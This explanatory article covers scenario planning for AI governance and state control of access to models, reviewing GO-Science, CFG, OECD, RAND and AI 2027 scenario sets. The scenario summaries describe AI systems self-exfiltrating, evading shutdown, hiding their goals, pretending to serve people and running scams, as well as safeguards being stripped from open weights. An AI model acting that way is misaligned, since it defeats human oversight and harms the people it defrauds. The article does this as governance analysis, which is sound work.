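# Scenario planning for AI governance, and the case of states controlling access to AI models

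## What scenario planning is and why AI planners use it

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without predicting which future will happen. A planning team writes a few contrasting accounts of how the world could look some years ahead, then checks how well its plans would work in each. Military analysts and an oil company made the method famous between the 1950s and the 1970s. Think tanks, AI safety researchers and government bodies such as the UK Government Office for Science now apply it to advanced AI, where well-informed people's forecasts differ by decades.

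### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one plausible future, written to test plans and not as a prediction. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and anyone can later score it against what happened.

To predict whether governments will decide who may use the strongest AI models, a forecaster first has to narrow the question. One narrower version is whether the United States will enact a law before the end of 2028 that requires a licence to release such a model. The forecaster gives a probability, say 30%, which can be scored in 2029. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the law passes and 0.09 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

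A scenario planner supposes that it is 2028 and governments decide who can use AI models. The planner then asks what led governments to do this, who has lost access, and whether a hospital that built its triage system on one of those models can still use it. The planner also writes at least one other scenario, in which governments stayed out, and asks the same questions about it. Unlike probability forecasts, the answers can't be graded with a Brier score.

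The second approach suits deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, also applies the term to disagreement about how the forces driving a system affect one another and how to value the results. Control over AI models involves all of these disagreements. Two officials may disagree about how fast the models will improve, whether restrictions would slow a rival country, and whether a safer world with fewer users is the better one.

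In practice, people use the word "scenario" more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question a user needs answered. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", for instance what will happen to access if present export rules continue. Exploratory scenarios answer "what can happen?" Normative scenarios start from a target, such as a world in which the public keeps access to good models and terrorists don't get dangerous ones, and answer "how could we get there?" Planners usually build normative scenarios by backcasting, which means starting from the desired future and working back to the steps that would lead to it.

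Börjeson and colleagues concede that the early scenario writers would have refused to call predictions scenarios. Most scenario work on AI governance is exploratory. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, analysed short stories that 119 people wrote about generative AI and the news five years ahead. They chose the exploratory form because it starts from the present and can be used to test policies.

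### From RAND to Shell

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out alternative paths to nuclear war to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to this work, but *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says the French government started just as early.

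In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) recommended scenarios as artificial case histories for subjects with a "paucity of actual examples". Critics found them divorced from reality, and he replied that the analyst is not predicting anything, and that nobody can be sure what is unrealistic about a future that has not happened. He wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned against keeping only the most plausible ones, because real history is full of events that observers would have dismissed beforehand.

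Pierre Wack took the idea into business. Since 1965 the oil company Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Then an internal study of the year 2000 concluded that the oil market would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. Wack, who worked for Shell's French company and knew Kahn's approach, experimented on a small scale by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and French oil regulation (liberalised or unchanged), into four scenarios. He wrote in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that the result was close to useless for decisions. Shell's top managers also found nothing to act on in a first worldwide set of scenarios in the early 1970s.

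The next set was better because Wack's team separated what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen, which he called "predetermined elements." His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which high water is certain to reach the towns downstream within days. The team, which Wack and his colleague Edward Newland each led at some point (Harvard Business Review, 2013), went through the oil exporters one by one. It found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for more revenue, so no country had a reason to pump as much as the industry's plans required.

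In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, an oil supply disruption occurred in 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, but the team deliberately made some of these scenarios hard to believe. The "three miracles" scenario required large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident in a world without spare capacity. Managers who had been ordering tankers and refineries could see what their plans assumed.

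The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, roughly as Shell's scenario had described but two years earlier. Wack also reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres really acted on the presentation in the months after it. He was writing about his own work twelve years later, so his account is better evidence of how the method operates than of how much it helps.

Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, while Wack's were closer to alternative end states. Planners today usually want both an end state and a believable sequence of events leading to it.

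### Katzke's argument for AI

In a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Corin Katzke argued by elimination for applying scenario planning to AI. He is concerned with existential risk, by which he means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Katzke cites a large survey of AI researchers whose authors warn that the respondents "are not accurate forecasters", because the answers lie so far apart that few of them can be near the truth, and because they shift with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), shows how large these effects are. The median respondent in 2023 expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour in 2116. That 69-year gap is large even allowing for the fact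 that automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question without changing the definition could move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Katzke thinks practised forecasters do somewhat better, but not by enough. They normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but the world has never gone through a transition to transformative AI. One analysis of a 2019 AI tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Katzke gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Other analysts dispute that the margin was narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute brought domain experts together with "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records, and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate,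 the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI.

Katzke concludes that AI governance should judge its strategies across several plausible futures rather than just one. He rightly presents this as a complement to forecasting, not a replacement for it. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI in recent years, and they treat the shift as evidence. Purely random forecasts would not keep moving in the same direction. A planner who gave a 2060 arrival the same attention as a 2030 one would be ignoring that evidence.

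The argument by elimination also has a gap, because if experts cannot forecast AI, they may also be unable to list its plausible futures. Katzke raises part of this problem when he notes that scenarios distilled from expert forecasts have only as much predictive value as the forecasts. The best defence is that experts have an easier task in scenario planning. They have to say that something could happen and how, but not whether the chance is 5% or 40%. They can still leave out the future that actually happens, and they have no scoring rule to alert them to the omission.

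Many decisions don't need a precise forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures rather than when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that it makes little operational difference whether the date is 2027 or 2030.

### Setting priorities without probabilities

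Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman write in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* that scenario planning alone does not show policymakers which futures are more likely. A ministry with money for only one programme cannot prepare equally for four futures, so it needs another way to choose among them.

Wack's school held that planners should never attach probabilities to scenarios, because numbers make a story look like a forecast and Wack wanted planners to stop relying on forecasts. Millett, who reviews the dispute, reports that the school usually said to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. But that instruction itself assigns probabilities. Four equally likely scenarios have a 25% chance each, and writing a fifth lowers each to 20%, even though nothing in the world has changed.

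Millett himself favours assigning probabilities to scenarios. He argues that managers drift towards the scenario they find most interesting, which is often the one that flatters the company, and that having to state a number makes them give reasons. He is hardly neutral, since he spent much of his career on software that assigns starting probabilities to as many as 24 factors and adjusts them for their effects on one another. But Shell's history supports him here, because its planners judged how likely their scenarios were, even though they didn't use percentages. Wack describes the disruption family as "the most likely outcome", and by 1973 his team had discarded futures it no longer believed in.

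One answer from planners is to start from the plan. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* has decision makers ask what distinguishes the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails, and what would let it succeed in more of them. They look for robust options, which do acceptably well in every scenario even if they are best in none. This can leave much less to settle about probability. Suppose a health service can build on a foreign company's model, worth 10 points if access continues and minus 4 if a foreign government cuts it off, or on a weaker domestic model worth 2 points either way. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the foreign model has the higher expected value when 10(1 − p) − 4p is greater than 2, or when p is below about 57%. If officials care only about the average result, those who put the risk at 10% and those who put it at 40% would both choose the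 foreign model, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

Sarma and colleagues suggest ranking scenarios by their consequences and by how unprepared people are for them. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know where to stop, since a bad enough outcome can justify almost any expense. Planners therefore have to use "plausible" to mean above some rough minimum probability.

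The remaining answer is to add probabilities after the scenarios are written. Katzke accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone must then judge which group is more likely. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) propose combining scenario planning with forecasting for this reason, and Agachi and her co-authors offer a procedure. Planners break each scenario into its drivers and then into observable signals, turn the signals into questions that forecasters can answer, and use the resulting probabilities to update the scenarios. This seems the most promising route because forecasters estimate the likelihood of individual signals rather than of a whole detailed story, which is nearly always improbable. For example, five independent details that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all coming true.

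### Closed and open weights

A government's options for controlling access to AI models depend on how developers distribute them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. A computer runs the model by loading the file and calculating a response from those numbers and the user's input. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can use the model.

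The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on servers that it owns or rents. People use the model through the company's app or by having their own software send requests over the internet, and they receive only the answers. The company can check who its customers are, block whole countries, refuse certain requests or switch the model off. State control of access means that a government decides, by law or pressure, who may use a model, when and on what terms. This is fairly easy to arrange for a closed model because the government only has to get the company to comply.

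Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it can take down the download page but cannot remove the copies on other people's machines. Each copy runs without contacting the developer, and its holder can duplicate it, pass it on or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The same is true of a stolen copy of a closed model. A state can punish users it identifies. It can also press hosting companies, which many people use to run the largest open-weight models because these need expensive servers. But it cannot recall the weights, so a state that wants firm control has to act before they are published.

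### The four tasks

Planners approach a question like this one in four steps. First, they choose the uncertainties that matter most and combine their possible outcomes into a small set of distinct futures. Second, they write a scenario for each future, explaining how it could come about and why the governments and companies in it would act as they do. Third, they watch indicators, which are observable events that are more likely in one scenario than in another, such as a new licensing law or a delayed release. Finally, they test each plan against every scenario to find where it fails and how to fix it.

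## Choosing the uncertainties and building the set of scenarios

A team planning for state control of AI models can list dozens of uncertainties, from how fast the models will improve to whether the US government will let allies use them. It cannot write a scenario for every combination of outcomes, so most of the work at this stage is cutting. The team first shortens the list of uncertainties, then narrows thousands of possible combinations to perhaps five or ten scenarios worth writing up.

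### From a long list to a short one

Planners usually rate each factor by how much it matters to the outcome and how uncertain it is. Factors that rate high on both are critical uncertainties. If a factor matters but its direction is fairly clear, it goes into the background of every scenario, like the predetermined elements in Wack's work at Shell.

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked this way in 2023, when it wrote its first AI scenarios in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team assumed that frontier models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or close to the frontier. Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 open questions, which the team grouped under five headings: capability, access to models, safety, use and geopolitics.

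The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used stricter criteria. For *The future of AI*, its 2025 set of scenarios, CFG began with 25 parameters that could change large decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. It then dropped any that were mainly a distant cause or a consequence of the others. It excluded public backlash because it matters mostly by making a treaty or a halt to bigger models more likely, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous the systems are.

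Nine parameters remained, each with a yes-or-no test so that people can check later how the uncertainty was resolved. For example, the answer for open weights is "yes" if the public can download at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

Rating the factors doesn't help if the list is bad. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, used software to sort academic papers on AI's future into topics by the words they contained, and then rated the topics for impact and uncertainty. Digital education, renewable energy and financial markets rated highest. A research topic such as renewable energy doesn't have two opposite outcomes, so it can't serve as an axis until somebody turns it into a question, such as whether data centres will outgrow the supply of clean power.

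### Two axes, four futures

The simplest way to turn uncertainties into scenarios is to pick two, give each a pair of extreme outcomes and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. Wack used this method in his early experiment with French gas supply and regulation. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, used it for the global governance of AI, with safety and responsibility as one uncertainty and inclusion and access as the other. One scenario is an ideal future in which trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In another the world gets safety at the expense of access, in a third it gets access at the expense of safety, and in the worst it gets neither.

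Both of the OECD's axes measure how well governance turns out, and everybody wants the same end of each. This makes the scenarios less useful for stress-testing a policy, which requires conditions that the planner does not control. An official who tests a licensing scheme in the ideal scenario learns only that it works when governance is already good. The four scenarios are easy to remember, though, and the worst one is a useful reminder that a world can lose access without becoming safer.

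CFG's two axes are better in this respect, because a European ministry controls neither. One is whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and the other is whether a single dominant actor leads development or several compete. CFG built its five scenarios, each with two endings, from the nine parameters, and uses the grid only to help readers find their way around the set. The grid alone would not have shown whether the dominant actor is a company or a government, which is important for model access.

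### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis lets a team use more than two axes. The team lists every combination of outcomes and removes the contradictory ones. Each yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of combinations, so five parameters give 32 and CFG's nine give 512.

Analysts judge pairs of outcomes because judging all 512 futures one by one would be slow and error-prone. Nine yes-or-no parameters form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of outcomes, so there are 144 judgements to make. Rejecting one combination removes every future that contains it, which is 128 of the 512. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of which traces of future human technology astronomers could detect, for example, scored each combination from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only those with a 2 or a 3. The researchers drew on arguments from the AI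 model Claude but made the final ratings themselves.

CFG worked through pairs and triplets and rejected combinations for three very different reasons, namely that they were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rejected triplet has a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, a leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no multilateral safety agreement. This is contradictory only if the front-runner is American, so CFG's rule also removed a future with a Chinese front-runner, which planners in Washington would very much want to consider.

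CFG also excluded a US-Chinese arms race in which AI has not begun to automate its own research. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without the explosive gains that automation could bring. That forecast is debatable, because Britain and Germany raced each other to build battleships before 1914 without the prospect of comparable gains.

CFG left out a third future, in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It accepts that this might happen, but it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set of scenarios small.

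CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, commented. CFG had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so the scenario now has both endings.

The main advantage of this method is that outsiders can challenge each rejection separately, as long as the team publishes its rejections. Its weakness is the number of futures it can produce. In his essay for Convergence Analysis, Katzke says that people can usually reason directly about scenarios with up to about four to six parameters. He cites Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law under different AI futures and got 486 combinations. They tested the law against each parameter separately rather than against every combination, which misses how the parameters interact.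 For example, human-level AI in five years may look worse than in twenty, but if making it safe turns out to be easy, sooner could be better.

### Expert clusters and single storylines

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) far exceeded that limit. According to Katzke, its 14 parameters had 47 possible values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked experts to forecast each parameter, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers.

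The method can handle far more parameters than people can, and it uses the links between them. But clusters form around what many experts already expect, so a future that only one respondent in fifty takes seriously will probably not form a cluster, even though it may be the one a government most needs to rehearse.

Every method so far depends on small groups of experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi technique to set priorities for research on AI forecasting. In this technique, organisers collect answers, send round a summary and ask again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the final ratings, which is normal for such studies. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) points out that an apparent consensus in groups this small can reflect the majority view or the group's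 dynamics. It proposes having one language model play the whole panel, which is easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. But this seems a poor remedy for groupthink, because every answer comes from the same model.

A single detailed storyline follows one path forward from the present. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which runs from the AI of 2025 to systems that improve themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that its defenders value the intermediate milestones because critics have to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a storyline can be implausible even if each step is plausible. The *AI 2027* team have since moved their own median estimates later, towards 2030.

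A single storyline is a poor substitute for a set of scenarios because it tests a plan against only one future. But writing a storyline year by year is a good way to develop a combination that remains after elimination, because it shows where a cause is missing. CFG drafted its scenarios this way, and some of them share the same opening years until a particular event makes them diverge.

### The GO-Science sets of 2023 and 2026

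GO-Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. In 2023 it gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to limit the number of possible scenarios. For access, for example, big technology companies control the models in one outcome, while start-ups and open-source developers play a larger part in the other.

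Five such axes gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that were especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science then restored detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. It consulted more than 70 experts over the project.

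GO-Science's methodology chapter gives the numbers but does not list the 19 rejected combinations or the reasons for rejecting each. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32 combinations, so if the team worked only by pairs, it must have ruled out at least three. Readers cannot tell which pairs, so they cannot reassess a rejection as they can with some of CFG's.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has six axes. The team separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. It also moved limits on computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis. The ends of each axis are the extremes GO-Science finds plausible for 2030, and a score of 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

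| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access where the narrative has a 3.

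GO-Science says the update uses "the same methodology" as the first set. It says it reviewed the uncertainties, rewrote the evidence for them and tested the scenarios in expert workshops and peer review. It does not say how many combinations it considered, which ones it rejected, whether it drew up a shortlist or whether anyone voted. A sixth axis with two ends would have doubled the starting list to 64 combinations, and scoring each of the six axes from 1 to 5 gives 15,625 possible combinations.

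The annex matches four of the scenarios to their closest predecessors from 2023 and explains the changed scores. For example, the Transformation Economy's adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because widespread job losses require many more firms to use AI. Only Augmented Growth is new. The annex reads more like a revision of the old set than a new search, though the team may have repeated the full elimination without describing it.

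It would have helped if GO-Science had published its elimination, because some of the pairs look awkward by its own reasoning. In its evidence on security, GO-Science says that no country can guarantee secure AI alone and that security needs internationally agreed standards. Yet the Transformation Economy scenario combines a 4 on security with a 1 on cooperation. The narrative eases this tension by attributing the safer systems to technical research and describing global enforcement as still difficult. That may be a good enough explanation, but readers can't tell whether anyone raised the problem.

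### How different the five scenarios are

A set of scenarios is useful only if they differ from one another. GO-Science publishes no measure of this, so the sums below give a rough one, based on its scores. Each sum adds up the differences between two scenarios on the six axes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, differ by 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 9. Two scenarios at opposite ends of every axis would differ by 24.

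| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

The closest pair, the Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 points apart, and they would still be the closest using the annex's score for Slow Burn. Three of those points come from security. AI mostly does what its operators intend in one scenario and hides its goals in the other, which is enough to make them different futures. The measure gives a point on security the same weight as a point on adoption, so it is better for finding pairs to re-examine than for deciding whether they are too alike.

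The set is quite varied. The average distance between two scenarios is 11.6, and the highest possible average for five scenarios is 14.4, because at most six of the ten pairs can be at opposite ends of any one axis. In the 2023 scores, which use five axes and allow a maximum distance of 20, two pairs of scenarios are only 5 apart by the same calculation.

Most of the improvement comes from cooperation, on which every 2023 scenario scored between 1 and 3. Scores for access became less spread out. In 2023 they were all 1s and 5s, the widest spread possible for five scenarios, whereas in 2026 they are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The scale has changed a little, so the comparison is rough, but the newer set gives less contrast to anyone planning for changes in who can use AI.

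### Faults in the construction

GO-Science's glossary says that axes should be independent of each other, but its annexes describe many links between them. More capable AI tends to bring wider adoption and displace more workers, and the scores for all three tend to rise together. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 points apart, the widest gap in the set, and 11 of those points come from capability, adoption and displacement. In effect, the measure counts much the same difference three times. Displacement stays within one point of adoption in every scenario except Augmented Growth, so scoring the two separately makes a real difference only there.

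The axes need to be loosely linked, so that analysts can rule out some combinations without one axis repeating another. If the axes were completely independent, every outcome on one axis would be compatible with every outcome on the others, and morphological analysis would have no incoherent combinations to eliminate.

A more serious fault for this subject is that the access axis combines several questions: how many companies and countries build frontier models, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, what the models cost, and whether the public can get them. The Transformation Economy, where two American companies hold nearly the whole market but AI is affordable for most purposes and sold to almost everybody, scores 1. Take-Off, where a government rations the strongest models by deciding who gets them first, scores 2, so the axis rates it as slightly more open than the Transformation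 Economy.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it gave the axis yet another meaning, using it to show whether the health system has the infrastructure to deploy AI at scale. Planners interested in state control should split the axis in two. One axis would measure how many developers are at the frontier, and the other would show whether companies or governments decide who may use their models. This produces a combination that none of the five scenarios is built around, in which many developers compete but all need a government's permission to serve their customers.

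Five scenarios also leave large gaps. The 2023 set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, a future of very capable open-source models, which had the top score on both capability and access. GO-Science merged it into what is now Take-Off because both involved AI that escapes human control. Yet their 2023 scores were 11 points apart out of 20, the second-largest difference in that set, and they were at opposite ends of the access axis. After the merger, no scenario combines highly capable AI with open access, although a government would find control hardest in that future.

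The sets also favour restricting access. In both GO-Science editions, every scenario with a 5 on access has a 1 or 2 on safety or security. CFG deliberately left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without misuse, and AI progress has stalled in its most benign open future. A proposal to restrict open-weight models will look good when tested against either set, partly because neither contains a future in which very capable open models do little harm.

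GO-Science's scenarios also leave out a full cut-off from AI models in the futures where the UK depends on AI most. GO-Science acknowledges that AI could become very capable without wide adoption, particularly if access is heavily constrained, but adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three of its higher-capability scenarios. An annex lists the conditions behind its high-adoption scenarios, including that the UK keeps its access to the models. GO-Science encourages departments to write their own versions and add sudden shocks, and a cut-off would be an obvious one to add. Planners could also write more scenarios, though CFG stopped at ten endings for fear of overwhelming its readers.

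Finally, GO-Science sensibly leaves out anything the UK government might do. If a scenario already contained a British licensing law, officials could not use it to find out whether Britain needs one. The rule made the 2023 set gloomy, since most of the experts consulted thought good outcomes would require government action, and GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign future. Augmented Growth is there partly to offset this.

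The rule excludes only British policies. American and Chinese policies appear throughout the scenarios, so the UK is affected by other governments' decisions about AI but makes none of its own. The scenarios therefore can't show how the US might respond if the UK restricted a model or paid for guaranteed access. A ministry in another country that used the scenarios would have to remove its own government's policies and add Britain's.

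## The futures that published scenario sets cover

Governments, think tanks and at least one AI company have published scenarios for advanced AI since 2025. The sets overlap, but they start from different questions, which explains much of what each one leaves out. Which set an official should read first depends on what they want to know, such as whether AI will still need human supervision in 2030 or what Europe could do if its AI suppliers threatened to leave.

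### How capable the best systems become

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only how good the best AI systems could be by the end of the decade. The paper was written for the OECD and draws on evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine specialists in AI and robotics. It describes four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, and gives a historical comparison for each. For a stall, the comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of the sound barrier and sharply rising drag.

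Each trajectory is illustrated with a projection of the longest task that AI can finish at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For software engineering, the projections start at about two hours. If progress stalls, the figure doubles once, to four hours, and stays there. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the figure reaches two days by mid-2030. At the recent rate of one doubling every seven months, it reaches 24 days. If each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, it passes a month.

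They also score nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the fastest trajectory, systems reach 4 on the two physical abilities, handling objects and acting as a robot in the real world, and 5 on the other seven. In eight variants, some abilities advance further than others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems can carry out long tasks but fail when they have to remember something they learned along the way.

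The specialists mostly expected progress to slow or continue, though all thought a much wider range of outcomes was plausible. The scenarios have no probabilities attached.

The paper doesn't specify who builds the systems or who can use them, which is a weakness for anyone interested in access. Hobbs and colleagues treat ownership and regulation only as factors that might speed up or slow down progress. But their trajectories can serve as one axis of a larger scenario set. GO-Science cites the paper, and its three capability levels closely match the upper three of the OECD's four, but it has no scenario in which progress stalls.

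### What AI does to a country

GO-Science wrote its five futures so that British government departments could work out what each would mean for their own area. The futures describe 2030, with a few notes on the following decade.

Augmented Growth and the Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare, because AI has the same abilities in both. It can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so unemployment in Britain stays stable and wages rise. In the Transformation Economy, firms automate suddenly from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new work. The lost wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all of the expected economic growth, and much of the profit goes overseas.

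AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and a fall in AI companies' valuations hurts the wider market. In Slow Burn, economic growth slows temporarily, but there is no recession. In Open Frontier, businesses and criminals switch to cheap open-weight models. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. China becomes the default supplier outside the US and Europe.

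In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task. A leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. People dismiss such concerns, partly because they are in a race with China and partly because the system is good at hiding its goals.

GO-Science produced the set with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. Outside advisers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. GO-Science acknowledges that it framed the futures around technology and politics. Departments concerned with loneliness, education or the quality of jobs will therefore have to add a lot themselves.

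RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures for the balance of power between countries, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. If a few actors control AGI, one country can pull far ahead of the rest, whereas decentralised development spreads power more widely, including to companies and other non-government groups. RAND does much of its research for the US government, so planners elsewhere may want to re-sort the futures by what their own country would gain.

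In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028. It has a more direct commercial interest than any other author here, because it sells frontier models and government policy affects its customers and its rivals' supply of chips.

### Who ends up with the power

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five stories in full and is meant to show policymakers which assumptions lead to which problems. Each story runs for two or more years before its endings diverge. Three run from mid-2025 to 2029, and the other two, Diplomacy and Take-off, continue into the early 2030s.

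The Plateau assumes that developers run out of good training data and that investors lose patience. The leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, gambles on one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run fails, people get cheap, modest AI that they have time to adapt to. If it works, a rival publishes an equally good open-weight model, a research group removes its safeguards by December 2027, and hackers then overwhelm small companies and town halls. Because the damage in this second ending comes from a sudden jump in capability, planners who want to test their plans against slow progress should use only the first.

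Big AI assumes that computing power decides who wins and that the US controls the supply. Three American companies end up with about 85% of the world market for advanced systems. In one ending, their AI agents do 40% of the mental work in the American economy by 2029. In the other, the EU tries to tighten its data rules and the companies warn that they may leave. European employers say they can't manage without them, and after months of talks the EU weakens the rules. Planners easily confuse losing access to AI with the threat of losing it, and this ending is valuable because the threat is enough to change European law without any loss of access.

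The Diplomacy scenario begins with an accident in which a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers while trying to make money for a user. The copies bring in around $140,000, mostly through scams, before FrontierAI and the US military shut them down. The sum is trivial, but the incident frightens the public, and governments that had been postponing cooperation agree to fund safety research together. Early in 2029, the US and China also agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models. In the better ending, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is lying, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI and taxes it at 25%. In the worse ending, safety research falls behind, and the agreement starts to break down in 2031 when each government allows itself a "controlled pilot".

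In the Arms Race, the US and Chinese governments both believe that AI will decide who is militarily dominant, and neither can check what the other is building. The US starts a secret project known to only 200 people, and China steals FrontierAI's models. By July 2028, China fears that the US is about to gain a permanent advantage. It proposes a pause in military AI, linked to its plans for Taiwan, but the US refuses because it could not verify the pause. China then either invades Taiwan, which leads to a war that AI systems largely run, or blockades it, which leads to a nuclear standoff and an uneasy truce with European inspectors.

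The Take-off scenario assumes that AI systems improve their own successors and that governments back their national champions instead of slowing them down. At the end of 2027, FrontierAI publishes an open-weight model that it describes as AGI, without disclosing that the model is five months out of date. By 2032, self-improving AI has either made almost everything abundant and taken over much of government, or only been pretending to serve people.

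Özcan and colleagues work for a think tank that promotes its own policies. One of its proposals is a European "CERN for AI", which runs Europe's safety research in Diplomacy. The proposal will therefore do rather well when tested against Diplomacy.

### What happens if AI takes over AI research

*AI 2027* concentrates on a possibility that the larger sets treat as one of several. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They think AI could kill everyone and want readers to take that seriously.

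The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains models to help with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's research about 50% faster. China, which is short of chips, responds by pooling its developers' work around one company, DeepCent. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, but China steals it in February.

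In March of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes software better than the best human programmers. But research goes only about four times faster than with people alone, because experiments still take computing power and someone still has to choose the right ones. In July, OpenBrain sells a smaller version to the public, and employers begin replacing staff. In September, it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes about a year's progress every week.

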